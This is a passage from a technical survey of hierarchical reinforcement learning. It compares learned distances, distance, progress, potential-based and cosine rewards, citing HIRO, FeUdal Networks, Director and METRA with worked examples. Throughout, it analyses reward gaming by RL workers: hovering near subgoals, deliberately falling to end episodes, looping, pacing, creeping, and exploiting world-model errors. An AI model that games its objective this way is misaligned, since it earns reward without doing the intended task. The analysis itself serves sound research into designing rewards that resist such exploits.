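Other methods learn a distance without building a graph. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) learns from the order of states in recorded movements. It takes three states from a recording, say at steps 10, 15 and 30, and trains a network to place the first closer to the second than to the third. Two points on either side of a wall should end up far apart, because no recorded movement goes quickly from one to the other. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) aims to estimate the smallest number of actions between two states, and in a medium-sized maze its learned distances closely reflected the walls.

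*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a learned estimate of travel time in a world of two rooms joined by a door. It compared pairs of points with the same straight-line separation, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The estimated travel time was 24% higher for pairs separated by the wall. The squared distance in the latent space of the system's learned simulator was 4% lower for those pairs, so by that measure they were slightly closer than pairs in the same room. A planner reached 98% of a set of distant goals using the time estimate, compared with 26% using the latent distance.

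Most of that difference, however, had little to do with the wall. The planner still reached 88% of the goals when it used the straight-line distance between positions decoded from the latent space, which ignores walls. Ignoring the wall therefore accounts for about ten percentage points of the difference. These results come from planners that chose actions with a simulator, and a worker learning from rewards might lose more or less.

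Training doesn't guarantee that a learned distance will follow the route. *ChronoSRL* (2026) compared its learned distances with the number of steps a simulated robot still needed in a large maze. With two additional training objectives, the two agreed well in order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Without those objectives, the estimates ran to tens of thousands of steps and had no clear positive relation to the real number. In another maze, removing one of them made the learned distance follow the straight line instead of the route. Even the full method could overestimate the remaining steps. This did no harm because the robot's policy used other predictions to choose its actions, but a worker rewarded directly by the distance would not have this protection.

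The shape of the latent space may be part of the problem. Many methods represent each state as a point in flat space and measure closeness by straight-line distance. According to *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), the network must then "unroll" a winding maze until straight-line distances match route lengths, which can take a very deep network. The paper instead uses hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent branching paths with little distortion. On humanoid mazes, its agents did better than flat-space agents whose networks were many times deeper.

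A symmetric distance, one that is the same in both directions, cannot correctly represent one-way moves. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a robot can drop from a ledge to the floor in one action but can never climb back. The travel distance is 1 going down and infinite going up. A symmetric distance assigns the same number to both directions, so it must be wrong for at least one. Straight-line distance in a latent space is symmetric, and so are the links in G4RL's graph.

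G2QDR records the direction of each link for this reason. In a task with a raised platform, adding G4RL to HLPS lowered success from 71% to 64%, while adding G2QDR raised it to 77%. Other methods learn a quasimetric, a distance that can differ by direction but is never longer than a route through a third point. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that at least one such method can be sensitive to errors in the structure it assumes.

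The learned distance also depends on the recorded experience. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) distinguishes the travel time of the policy that collected the data from that of the best possible policy. Methods that read travel times directly from recordings often estimate the collecting policy's time. If earlier workers wandered for 40 steps before reaching the far side of the wall, such a method learns a distance near 40, even though 12 steps would be enough. If a worker has only reached the near side of the wall, it has no recorded route to the other side, so the network's estimate for the subgoal has no data to support it.

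## When does a worker gain more by hovering, circling or ending the episode than by arriving?

A worker may earn more reward by not arriving at its subgoal, even when nothing blocks its way. If every step earns a positive reward and arrival ends the command, the worker can collect more by staying nearby. When the reward at every step is negative, it can do better by ending the episode early, even through an accident. The best choice also depends on what the learning method assumes happens after the command or episode ends.

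### Hovering next to the subgoal

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a designer prefers positive numbers and uses this worker reward:

r = 1 / (1 + distance after the step)

The reward at each step is 1 at the subgoal, 0.5 one unit away and close to 0 far away. The command ends when the worker arrives, or after ten steps. A worker one unit away earns a total of 1 if it steps straight onto the subgoal, but 5 if it stays where it is for all ten steps. Waiting for nine steps and arriving on the tenth would earn 5.5, but the worker can only time this reliably if it observes how many steps are left.

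The problem comes from combining the formula with a rule that stops the rewards on arrival. A designer who checks the formula position by position will find nothing wrong, because it always gives a closer position a higher reward.

The answer also depends on the worker's value estimate, its prediction of later rewards. The figures above assume that the estimate counts no rewards after arrival. If it continues as though the same subgoal still applied, the predicted reward at the subgoal is 1 per step, twice as much as for hovering, so arriving is better.

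The estimate could also continue into the next command. Suppose commands now end only on arrival and each new subgoal is five units away. The five steps of each walk earn 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.46 per step. Hovering earns 0.5 per step, so it is still slightly better. If the subgoals are four units apart, the average rises to 0.52 and arriving becomes better. In this setup, the distance to the manager's next subgoal determines whether the worker completes the current one.

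### Ending the episode to stop the penalties

The distance reward has the opposite sign. As before, a worker that walks straight to a subgoal five units away earns −10 in total. If it instead falls over on the first step, still five units away, and the fall ends the episode, it earns −5, so falling earns more than arriving. From three units away, both earn −3, and from any closer, arriving earns more. The incentive to fall is strongest when the subgoal is far away.

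A learning method usually treats everything after the end of an episode as worth 0. When the reward is the negative distance to the subgoal, 0 is the best possible value, so the fallen robot is assigned the same future value as one that stands on its subgoal forever. If the method instead kept counting rewards after the fall, with the robot lying five units from its subgoal, the reward would be −5 at every later step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the return would be −500, and falling would be the worst choice.

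HIRO's estimate counts rewards past the end of a command. In the made-up example, this makes falling more attractive if the estimate still stops at the end of the episode. If 20 commands remain and each earns −10, completing them all earns −200 without discounting, while falling immediately earns −5. A penalty of 6 for falling would be enough to make it worse than continuing if one command remained, but far too little if 20 did.

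### Imitation learners that loop or stop early

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

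They explain that with the positive formula, an agent gains by moving in loops or taking tiny steps near the places the expert visited, without finishing the task. They demonstrate this with three states in a row, ending at the goal. The expert takes two steps to the goal. The agent can instead step forward, step back and step forward again before going to the goal. In their calculation, each step from the first state to the second earns about 0.30, the step back almost nothing and the final step about 0.48. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the route with the loop 1.06. The loop would be worse only if the first step earned less than about 2% as much as the last.

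Their experiments show how much the sign of the reward matters. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that benefits from staying upright longer, they replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5. The agent then received the same positive reward whatever it did, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score because that reward was enough to teach it to keep the episode going.

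The same formula failed completely on robot-arm tasks that had to be finished quickly, such as reaching a block in as few frames as possible, although the agent had 600 human demonstrations to learn from. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent. Agents commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

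Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by no longer assuming that the state after an episode ends is worth 0. They added it to the training data as a separate state, and the discriminator learned a reward for it from the expert's recordings. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, ending there becomes valuable. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. A designer could similarly give arrival a value that makes up for the rewards the worker loses by ending the command.

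These agents had no manager, but hierarchical systems also use rewards with a fixed sign. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) rewards its worker with the negative distance to the subgoal. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* uses the negative squared distance plus G4RL's learned connection score. In the falling example, squaring the distances changes the returns to −30 for walking and −25 for falling, so falling is still better before the score is added. Close to the subgoal, a large enough connection score makes the total positive, so the same formula can also favor hovering if arrival ends the command.

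Some designs weaken these incentives by adding the task reward. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Khehra and Cini, 2023) describes a hierarchy in which separate workers control a robot's joints. The workers can learn from their goal rewards alone or from those plus the task reward. The task reward can offset the gain from hovering or falling only if it is large enough and depends on what the worker does.

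The evidence here includes no observed case of a worker under a manager hovering or ending an episode to avoid penalties. For hierarchies, both behaviours are predictions from the reward formulas, supported by how imitation learners behave. Success rates alone can't show whether a worker is ending episodes on purpose, because they drop both when it falls deliberately and when it can't yet walk.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

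If the worker is rewarded only for getting closer to the subgoal, it earns nothing while hovering or after falling. This seems to solve both problems, but the designer also has to decide what reward the worker gets for moving away.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

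Klassen's slides reduce the problem to four states in a row leading to a goal worth 100. Each move between the states gives a reward of −1, and moving towards the goal adds 3. One move forward and one back therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting or a time limit, going back and forth forever earns more than the 100 at the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a bonus on their small grids, where an agent must turn before it can reverse direction. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions and earns about 0.118. Repeating this forever with γ = 0.99 gives a return of about 2.0, roughly the same as going to the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with the bonus learned the task. This is consistent with the calculation but doesn't prove that each agent failed by going back and forth.

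### Charging for retreat

The natural correction is to charge the worker for moving away exactly what it earns for moving closer. This gives a *progress reward*, equal to the reduction in distance at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result about rewards of this kind. Let Φ, the potential, be any fixed function that assigns a number to each state. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

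F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to an existing reward for each move from state s to s′, where Φ is a function of the state and γ is the discount factor, does not change which policies are best. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer cannot guarantee this for any other added reward. If Φ is minus the distance to the subgoal and there is no discounting, F is the progress reward. The ordinary distance reward does not have this guarantee because it gives the worker Φ itself at every step instead of the change in Φ.

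The reason becomes clear when the shaping rewards along a route are added up with their discounts:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

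γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Without discounting, a loop earns nothing, because it starts and ends in the same state. In Klassen's row of states, a move back now loses the 3 that a move forward earns. The round trip totals 2 − 4 = −2, which is the sum of the −1 penalties for the two moves.

With discounting, a loop can earn a small amount when the potential is negative. For example, a six-step loop that starts and ends five units from the subgoal earns about 0.29 with γ = 0.99. The worker loses this gain if it then goes to the subgoal, where the potential is 0, because the discounted shaping rewards for the whole route add up to −Φ(s₀), or 5, with or without the loop.

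This made-up comparison combines the earlier examples. The worker starts five units away, the command lasts at most ten steps, and there is no discounting.

| Behaviour | 1 / (1 + distance) | Distance reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the subgoal, which ends the command | 2.28 | −10 | 5 |
| Walks to one unit away and stays there | 4.28 | −16 | 4 |
| Falls on the first step, which ends the episode | 0.17 | −5 | 0 |

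Only the progress reward makes arriving the best of the three, because the command ends and the worker's final distance still counts. The theorem treats the end of an episode differently.

### What happens to the potential at the end

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states that the original guarantee requires a problem that continues forever or has an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be 0 in every state that ends an episode. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach the absorbing state, according to Klassen's slides.

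Setting the potential to 0 when an episode ends makes falling earn as much shaping reward as arriving. If the robot falls five units from its subgoal, its potential jumps from −5 to 0, so it earns 5. Walking to the subgoal from there also earns 5 in total. The worker therefore needs a separate reward for arriving to prefer it to falling.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the same effect with lava. They scaled the straight-line distance so that the potential was −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same shaping reward, so the task reward still makes the goal the better choice, as the theorem guarantees. But early in training, an agent may respond to the large reward for the single step. The straight-line potential more than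 doubled the number of deaths in lava during that period.

The size of the rewards can also mislead a learner. With a negative potential, an agent that stands still receives a small positive shaping reward at each step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent could collect an undiscounted total of 3.24 by standing still at its starting distance for a full 324-step episode. The same term adds only about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode. The shaping doesn't change which policy maximizes the discounted return, but the training method also rescales rewards by their observed size.

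The theorem also shows why a worker needs more than the shaping reward. If the worker earns nothing else, all policies are equally good before shaping, so they must be equally good afterwards. A worker that waits forever two units from its subgoal earns 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 2, the same as a worker that walks to the subgoal. The designer therefore has to add a reward for arriving, and the shaping reward then makes arriving easier to learn.

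### Commands that are too short

A command that runs out of time is different from one that ends in a terminal state. The worker may be anywhere, and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over. At the wall from the previous section, this term determines whether the worker sets out. Without discounting, the progress reward for a command adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Waiting two units from the subgoal earns 0. The detour earns the following amounts, depending on when the command ends:

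| Command period | Final distance on the detour | Progress reward for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 4 | −2 |
| 10 steps | 2 | 0 |
| 11 steps | 1 | 1 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 2 |

The detour earns the same as waiting at 10 steps and more from 11, compared with 20 for the distance reward. Discounting doesn't change the comparison if the designer uses the full formula for F, because the leftover term is discounted equally for both choices. The local optimum remains, though, because the first five steps lose about 3.4 in progress.

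When a command lasts eight steps, the worker can't reach the subgoal by any route, so a reward for arriving doesn't favor any of them. The leftover term makes waiting better than starting the detour. If the manager then sets the same subgoal again, a worker that waited is still at the wall, while one that spent the eight steps on the detour needs only four more.

The leftover term is small in long episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's episodes lasted up to 324 steps, and after 324 steps discounting had reduced the term to about 4% of the final potential. With the same discount factor, about 90% remains after a ten-step command. The theorem's guarantee is therefore nearly exact for their agents but can fail for a worker given short commands.

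One possible fix is to set the potential to 0 whenever time runs out. This removes the leftover term, but all routes then earn the same total shaping reward over the command, so a worker that can't arrive in time has no reason to head for the subgoal. The other fix is to let the worker's estimate continue into the next command, as HIRO's does. The potential then has to change with the subgoal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. For a worker, this means subtracting the old potential and adding the new one when the command changes. If the next subgoal is five units away, a worker standing on the current one loses 5 at the changeover and earns it back by walking to the new subgoal.

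Learned distances complicate this because the potential changes whenever the network that estimates them is updated, while the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of methods whose rewards can change during training, and examines when such guarantees still hold with stored experience, learned value estimates and rescaled rewards. All three matter when a hierarchy's worker is trained on old experience with a learned distance.

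### A better route to the subgoal, but not to the task

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward the worker already has. If that reward is for arriving at the subgoal, it still doesn't depend on the task. In the earlier example with two doors, even a perfect potential for leaving the room would only help the worker learn sooner to use door A, which is the wrong door for the task.

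A designer could deliberately use the leftover term to change the worker's choice. If the designer sets the potential to minus the number of steps to the final target, and does not set it to 0 when the worker leaves the room, the leftover term works like Dietterich's pseudo-reward and the worker takes door B. This breaks the condition that keeps the worker's original objective unchanged.

Shaping the manager's reward is different because the manager's original reward is the task reward. Srivastava and Jerath note that most hierarchies add guidance only for the worker and leave the manager with the sparse task reward. Their method gives the manager a potential based on how predictable the worker's final state is for each subgoal. In their illustration, a manager unsure whether the worker can get through a narrow doorway would favour a nearby junction that the worker reaches more reliably.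 They argue that the potential-based form keeps the manager's best policy unchanged.

That argument needs some care, because their potential depends on the manager's action as well as on the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* cites Behboudian and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that an earlier method for turning arbitrary rewards into action-dependent potentials can change the best policy after all.

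## What does a worker learn when it is rewarded for moving in a direction?

A worker rewarded for moving in a direction learns to line up its movements with the direction it was given. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two, which doesn't depend on how far the worker moves or where it stops. The worker can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward while barely moving, or while running far past the place it was meant to reach. The results of the main experiments seem to conflict on whether directions make good subgoals, partly because the experiments tested different things in different goal spaces.

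### How FeUdal Networks scores a direction

The directions in FeUdal Networks are directions in a learned latent space, not compass directions. The system learns from images, such as the screen of a video game. A neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, and a further layer, which the manager learns, turns this list into a point s in the latent space. At every time step the manager outputs a vector in the same space and divides it by its length, so every subgoal g has length 1 and specifies only a direction.

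The worker's reward at step t is an average of c cosines:

rₜ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

Vezhnevets and colleagues set c to 10. Each term compares the command from i steps ago with the worker's net movement since then. A worker that has moved straight in the direction of all ten commands receives a reward of 1.

The worker chooses its actions using the sum of recent commands. This sum passes through a linear map with no constant term, so the worker's network can't learn to replace the commands with a fixed input. This design ensures that the commands influence the worker's actions, but the worker still needs the reward to learn to move in the commanded direction.

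Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to places as subgoals for two reasons. They expected a worker to be better at shifting the latent state in some direction than at taking it to an arbitrary point. They also wanted the same command, such as "evade an enemy" or "swim up for air", to be useful in many situations.

Some results suggest that a direction in a learned space can work much like a destination. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers held one command fixed for a whole episode and mapped where the submarine went. Different commands took it to different areas of the screen, and one made it surface for oxygen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms and traps, they looked for the later state that best matched each command. For many commands, this was one of the same few landmarks, including a ladder and a key. However, these workers also received the game's own reward,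 which may have taught them some of this behaviour.

### What the cosine leaves out

The examples below are made up. Suppose the command is due east. A step of 0.1 units east scores 1, and so does a step of 10 units east. A step that goes 10 units east and 1 unit north scores 10/√101, or about 0.995. Ten steps of 0.1 units east therefore earn 10 and cover one unit, while ten of the longer, slightly off-course steps move the worker 100 units east and earn about 9.95. If a robot can aim better when it moves slowly, the reward favours moving slowly. The manager's training rule in FeUdal Networks uses the same cosine between command and net movement, so it doesn't depend on the length of the movement either.

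The wall from the earlier grid example shows what happens when nothing tells the worker to stop. To get from (−1, 0) to its subgoal at (1, 0), the worker first has to go five steps north or south to clear the wall. A designer could keep the command due east throughout, or re-aim it at the subgoal after every step, as HIRO's adjustment rule does. Standing still has no direction, so suppose it scores 0. These are the single-step cosines added up over 12 steps:

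| Behaviour | Command stays due east | Command re-aimed at the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Steps north and back, six times | 0 | 2.68 |
| Walks round the wall to the subgoal | 2 | 2.69 |
| Rounds the wall and keeps going east | 7 | −4.02 |

With a fixed command, the worker no longer gains by waiting. Its steps north earn 0 because they are at right angles to the command, and its steps east then earn 1 each. The detour earns more than waiting for commands of at least six steps, whereas the distance reward requires at least 20. But the worker has no reason to turn south on the far side, so its best route ends at (6, 5), about seven units from the subgoal.

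Re-aiming the command penalizes the worker for running past the subgoal, but it also rewards pacing back and forth. The first step north scores 0, but the step back scores about 0.45, because from (−1, 1) the subgoal lies partly to the south. Making this round trip six times earns almost as much as reaching the subgoal.

Pacing brings the worker even more reward when it is close to the subgoal. Suppose it stands half a unit west of the subgoal and steps one unit east, crossing the subgoal. That step scores 1, the command then flips to west, and the step back also scores 1. The worker can get the maximum reward at every step by pacing across the subgoal, even though it gets 0 for standing on it.

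The cosine also depends on the scale of each feature. Suppose a latent state has two features: a location between 0 and 100, and a number that is 1 if the agent holds a key and 0 if it doesn't. If the manager commands the agent to move ten units and pick up the key, the command points along (10, 1). Moving without picking up the key scores 0.995, and doing both scores 1. The key adds only 0.005, even if the task is impossible without it. The manager could command the key alone, (0, 1), but then a worker that picks it up while moving ten units scores only 0.10. No designer chooses these scales in a learned latent space, and they can shift during training.

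*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes a similar problem in agents given written instructions. A neural network turns the instruction and a record of the agent's behaviour into vectors, and the reward is based on the cosine between them. Some behaviour scores well without ever reaching the goal, because the vectors reflect shared words more than differences in outcome. Unfinished tasks and steps done in the wrong order can also score highly. This supports the concern that an angle in a learned space may not reflect the feature that matters, although these vectors represent whole sequences of behaviour rather than single movements.

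### What averaging over ten steps changes

If each step is scored separately, a worker can also collect reward by going in loops. Suppose the command stays due east, and the worker takes four steps of one unit east and then one jump of four units west. The steps east earn 4 and the jump, despite its length, loses only 1, so the worker gains 3 and ends up where it started. A walking robot could hardly make such a jump, but in a latent space learned from images, a sudden change of screen might move the state a long way in one step.

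The averaging in FeUdal Networks removes the net reward from this loop. Once the loop is running, the last ten steps cover it twice. At the eastern end, eight of the ten earlier positions are to the west and two are in the same place, so the reward is 0.8. After the jump, it is −0.8. The rewards over one loop are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 0. A worker that steps one unit forward and one unit back gets no net reward with or without averaging.

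Longer loops still earn reward under averaging. If the worker takes 20 steps east before jumping back, each loop of 21 steps earns 19 with single-step scoring and 10 with averaging. Steady movement east would earn 21, so even with averaging the worker gets almost half the maximum while ending each loop where it started. Pacing across a re-aimed subgoal also still earns reward, at 0.5 per step instead of 1.

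With averaging, small detours reduce the reward less. If the goal direction is east, a worker that alternates between steps north-east and south-east scores 0.71 per step when each step is scored separately, but 0.96 with the ten-step average, because its net movement is almost due east. Averaging doesn't affect creeping, since a worker that moves straight in the goal direction scores 1 at any speed.

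Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a version with c = 1. It performed worse than the full system, but the drop was smaller than for most of their other changes. This result doesn't show how much the averaging helped the worker, because c also sets the time horizon used to train the manager.

### Director compares states instead of movements

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, which also uses angles, but between states and goals. Director learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from each action and describes every situation with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a goal vector of the same kind, and the worker's reward measures how similar the agent's new vector is to the goal vector.

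The ordinary cosine of the two vectors depends only on their directions from the origin, the point where all 1,024 numbers are 0. Hafner and colleagues argued that this encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where a small move in the right direction matches any goal. For example, suppose the space has two features and the goal is (0, 10). A worker at (0.1, 0) gets a cosine of 1 by moving about 0.14 units to (0, 0.1). A worker at (10, 0) that stays 10 units from the origin has to move about 14 units for the same score.

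Director therefore uses a formula called max-cosine:

r = (g/m) · (s′/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s′‖

The dot product g · s′ equals ‖g‖ ‖s′‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. Dividing by m² cancels the larger length once and leaves it once in the denominator:

r = cos θ × (smaller length / larger length)

The worker now has to match both the angle and the length of the goal. The table compares this with other formulas for a goal of length 10 and three states that point in exactly the right direction:

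| Formula | State of length 0.1 | State of length 10 (the goal) | State of length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-cosine | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dot product | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Dot product divided by ‖g‖² | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance reward | −9.9 | 0 | −10 |

Director also avoids the hovering problem from the previous section, because reaching the goal early doesn't end the command and the worker's value estimate continues as though the same goal still applied.

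The argument about the origin is a design rationale with no measured result to support it. In an appendix, Hafner and colleagues compared max-cosine with the last three formulas in the table, but not with plain cosine. They wrote that cosine similarity had worked better than distance in their experience, but gave no figures for plain cosine.

Hafner and colleagues found that max-cosine and both dot products performed well across the tasks, while the distance reward did substantially worse. They noted that both dot products encourage the worker to overshoot the length of its goal. In the table, a state twice as long as the goal earns twice as much as the goal itself. Agents trained on these rewards may have done well anyway because the workers couldn't lengthen their state vectors by much, or because overshooting did little harm to the tasks, but we can't tell which from the task scores alone.

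Hafner and colleagues suspected that distance did worse because it depends on every feature. With a dot product, a manager can make a feature irrelevant by setting it to 0 in the goal. If the goal is (10, 0) and the state is (10, 5), the dot product is 100, the same as at the goal, while the distance reward falls from 0 to −5. But max-cosine, the formula Director uses, also falls, from 1 to 0.8, because the second feature makes the state vector longer. Their explanation fits dot products better than it fits max-cosine.

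A policy trained inside a world model can also exploit the model's errors, earning a high predicted reward for behaviour that would fail in the real environment. Director trains both its manager and its worker on sequences generated by its world model. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) describes a hierarchy with a separate world model at each level. The hierarchy did not beat conventional methods on final returns, and the paper identifies exploitation of the higher-level model as a central obstacle.

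### Why the experiments disagree

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a version of FeUdal Networks in which the manager specified places instead of directions, and they changed the worker's reward to match. It performed significantly worse than the original. A year later, Nachum and colleagues made the opposite change to HIRO, replacing its distance reward with a cosine reward like the one in FeUdal Networks and keeping everything else the same.

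They used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In Ant Gather, the robot scores 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb. In Ant Maze, it has to get round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to shove a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The last three columns are success rates, and all figures are averages over ten runs of the best policy found within 10 million steps:

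| Version of HIRO | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with distance reward | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned goal space | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FeUdal Networks' training rule for the manager | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| All three changes | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No official code for FeUdal Networks was available, so Nachum and colleagues had to recreate these parts, and the last row only approximates that system. Results also varied widely between runs. For the cosine reward in Ant Maze, the paper reports 0.16 ± 0.33 and calls 0.33 a standard error. But the standard error of ten success rates between 0 and 1 that average 0.16 can't exceed about 0.12, so 0.33 is probably the standard deviation. A deviation that large suggests that one or two runs learned the maze fairly well and most of the others failed.

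The two results conflict less than they seem to. FeUdal Networks compared commands relative to the current state with fixed places. HIRO's subgoals are also relative, but they have a length. Replacing the distance reward with a cosine removes the effect of that length. Relative commands could therefore be better than fixed places, as Vezhnevets and colleagues found, and still work better with a length than without one.

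The goal spaces also differ. FeUdal Networks learns its latent space during training, so the meaning of a point may change. Following a general direction in such a space might be easier for a worker than reaching an exact point. HIRO's positions and joint angles keep the same meaning throughout training, so the distances between them are informative from the start, and a cosine reward discards that information.

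The joint angles may cause another problem for the cosine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the manager commands a move of 10 units east with no change in the legs. In one HIRO step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the body moves 0.1 units east while one joint swings by 0.5 radians. The cosine is then only about 0.20, because the joint's swing is much larger than the body's movement. A cosine reward on these features can therefore penalise the leg movements the robot needs to walk. The distance reward hardly changes with the swing while the target is still far away.

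The low scores may mean that HIRO's workers exploited the cosine, or that leg movements obscured the signal and the workers never learned to walk well. The manager also couldn't use the size of a command to control the worker, because the worker received the same reward for a command of one unit as for a command of ten.

Running past the target may also have contributed. In the three navigation tasks, the robot succeeded only if it was within five units of the target on the last step of the episode. In Ant Gather, it didn't need to stop anywhere. The cosine version kept 28% of the original's score in Ant Gather, compared with 16% in Ant Maze, 7% in Ant Push and 11% in Ant Fall. The smaller drop in Ant Gather fits this explanation, but scores there varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

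Nachum and colleagues reported results for the whole system but not the rewards their workers earned. Average cosines near 1 in failed runs would mean the problem was the reward, while averages near 0.2 would suggest that the workers hadn't learned to follow commands. Recording how far the robot moved along each command would also show whether it was creeping. These measurements are also missing for FeUdal Networks and Director, so none of the three comparisons shows how often a worker earned a high reward for useless movement.

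Director's results are further evidence that the best reward formula depends on the goal space. Distance was the best reward tested on HIRO's positions and joint angles, but the worst of the four tested on Director's 1,024 learned features.

### Rewarding the length of the movement

A simple way to discourage creeping is to keep the dot product but stop dividing by the length of the movement. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, used this reward:

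r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here φ is a neural network that maps each state to a point in a latent space, and z is a direction in that space. METRA first trains a policy without a task, so that the policy learns a range of skills that later tasks can use. METRA picks z at random for each episode and keeps it fixed throughout, so there is no manager at this stage.

With a z of length 1, a latent movement of 0.1 in the right direction now earns 0.1 and a movement of 1 earns 1. The rewards telescope like the progress reward, so without discounting a whole route earns only its net movement along z:

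(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z

A loop therefore earns nothing, however long it is and however unequal its steps are. FeUdal Networks' average only achieves this for some loops.

This formula has a new weakness, because the network could raise every reward by stretching the latent space. METRA prevents this by requiring that one step in the environment change the latent state by at most 1, so the latent distance between two states can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

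The limit also affects which features matter. A feature that takes 50 steps to change can shift the latent state by up to 50, while one that changes in a single step can shift it by at most 1. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot whose latent space captures running in every direction but not every possible leg pose. Giving less weight to quick changes should reduce the problem of swinging joints that HIRO's cosine version may have had. But if picking up the key takes one step, it still counts for little next to a long walk, however important it is to the task.

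METRA learned varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid directly from images. Park and colleagues say no earlier method had done this without being given a task. METRA rewards the policy for moving as far as possible in the direction z, which suits exploration. But a worker with this reward would run past its subgoal unless the manager changed the command in time.

Other recent systems still use a plain cosine. Marzi and colleagues reward the workers that control a robot's joints with 1 plus the cosine of the angle between command and movement. The result is always between 0 and 2, so the workers don't receive negative rewards early in training, before they have learned to follow commands. But a worker that moves at right angles to every command earns 1 per step, or 1,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. A worker that follows every command perfectly but crashes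 after 400 steps earns 800. This may be harmless in their walking tasks, where staying upright helps with the task and the workers also receive the task reward.

Marzi and colleagues warn that a badly designed score can lead to degenerate solutions, because the goals are learned and depend partly on the state. Still, on a simulated two-legged walker, their full system achieved a higher average return than a version without the cosine reward. The weaker versions they tested were more likely to learn poor ways of moving, such as jumping instead of walking.

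*When to Re-Plan* (2026) applies the idea to a neural network for reasoning problems. One part of the network sets a direction, and a cosine term in the training objective encourages the internal state of another part to move along it. The term depends on the direction of the net movement over the whole command period, but not on the distance. In the paper's illustration, with a one-step period, the direction changes too often for the movements to add up. With three steps they add up, and with eight the worker drifts past the subgoal. A shorter command period limits how far a worker can overshoot, but requires the manager to make more decisions to complete the same task.

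## Does rewarding only arrival solve the problem?

The arrival reward gives a worker nothing for being near its subgoal or for moving towards it, so hovering, pacing and creeping no longer earn anything. But the designer still has to decide how close counts as arriving. A penalty for every step also gives the worker a reason to hurry, even when the task requires it to wait.

### Learning from misses

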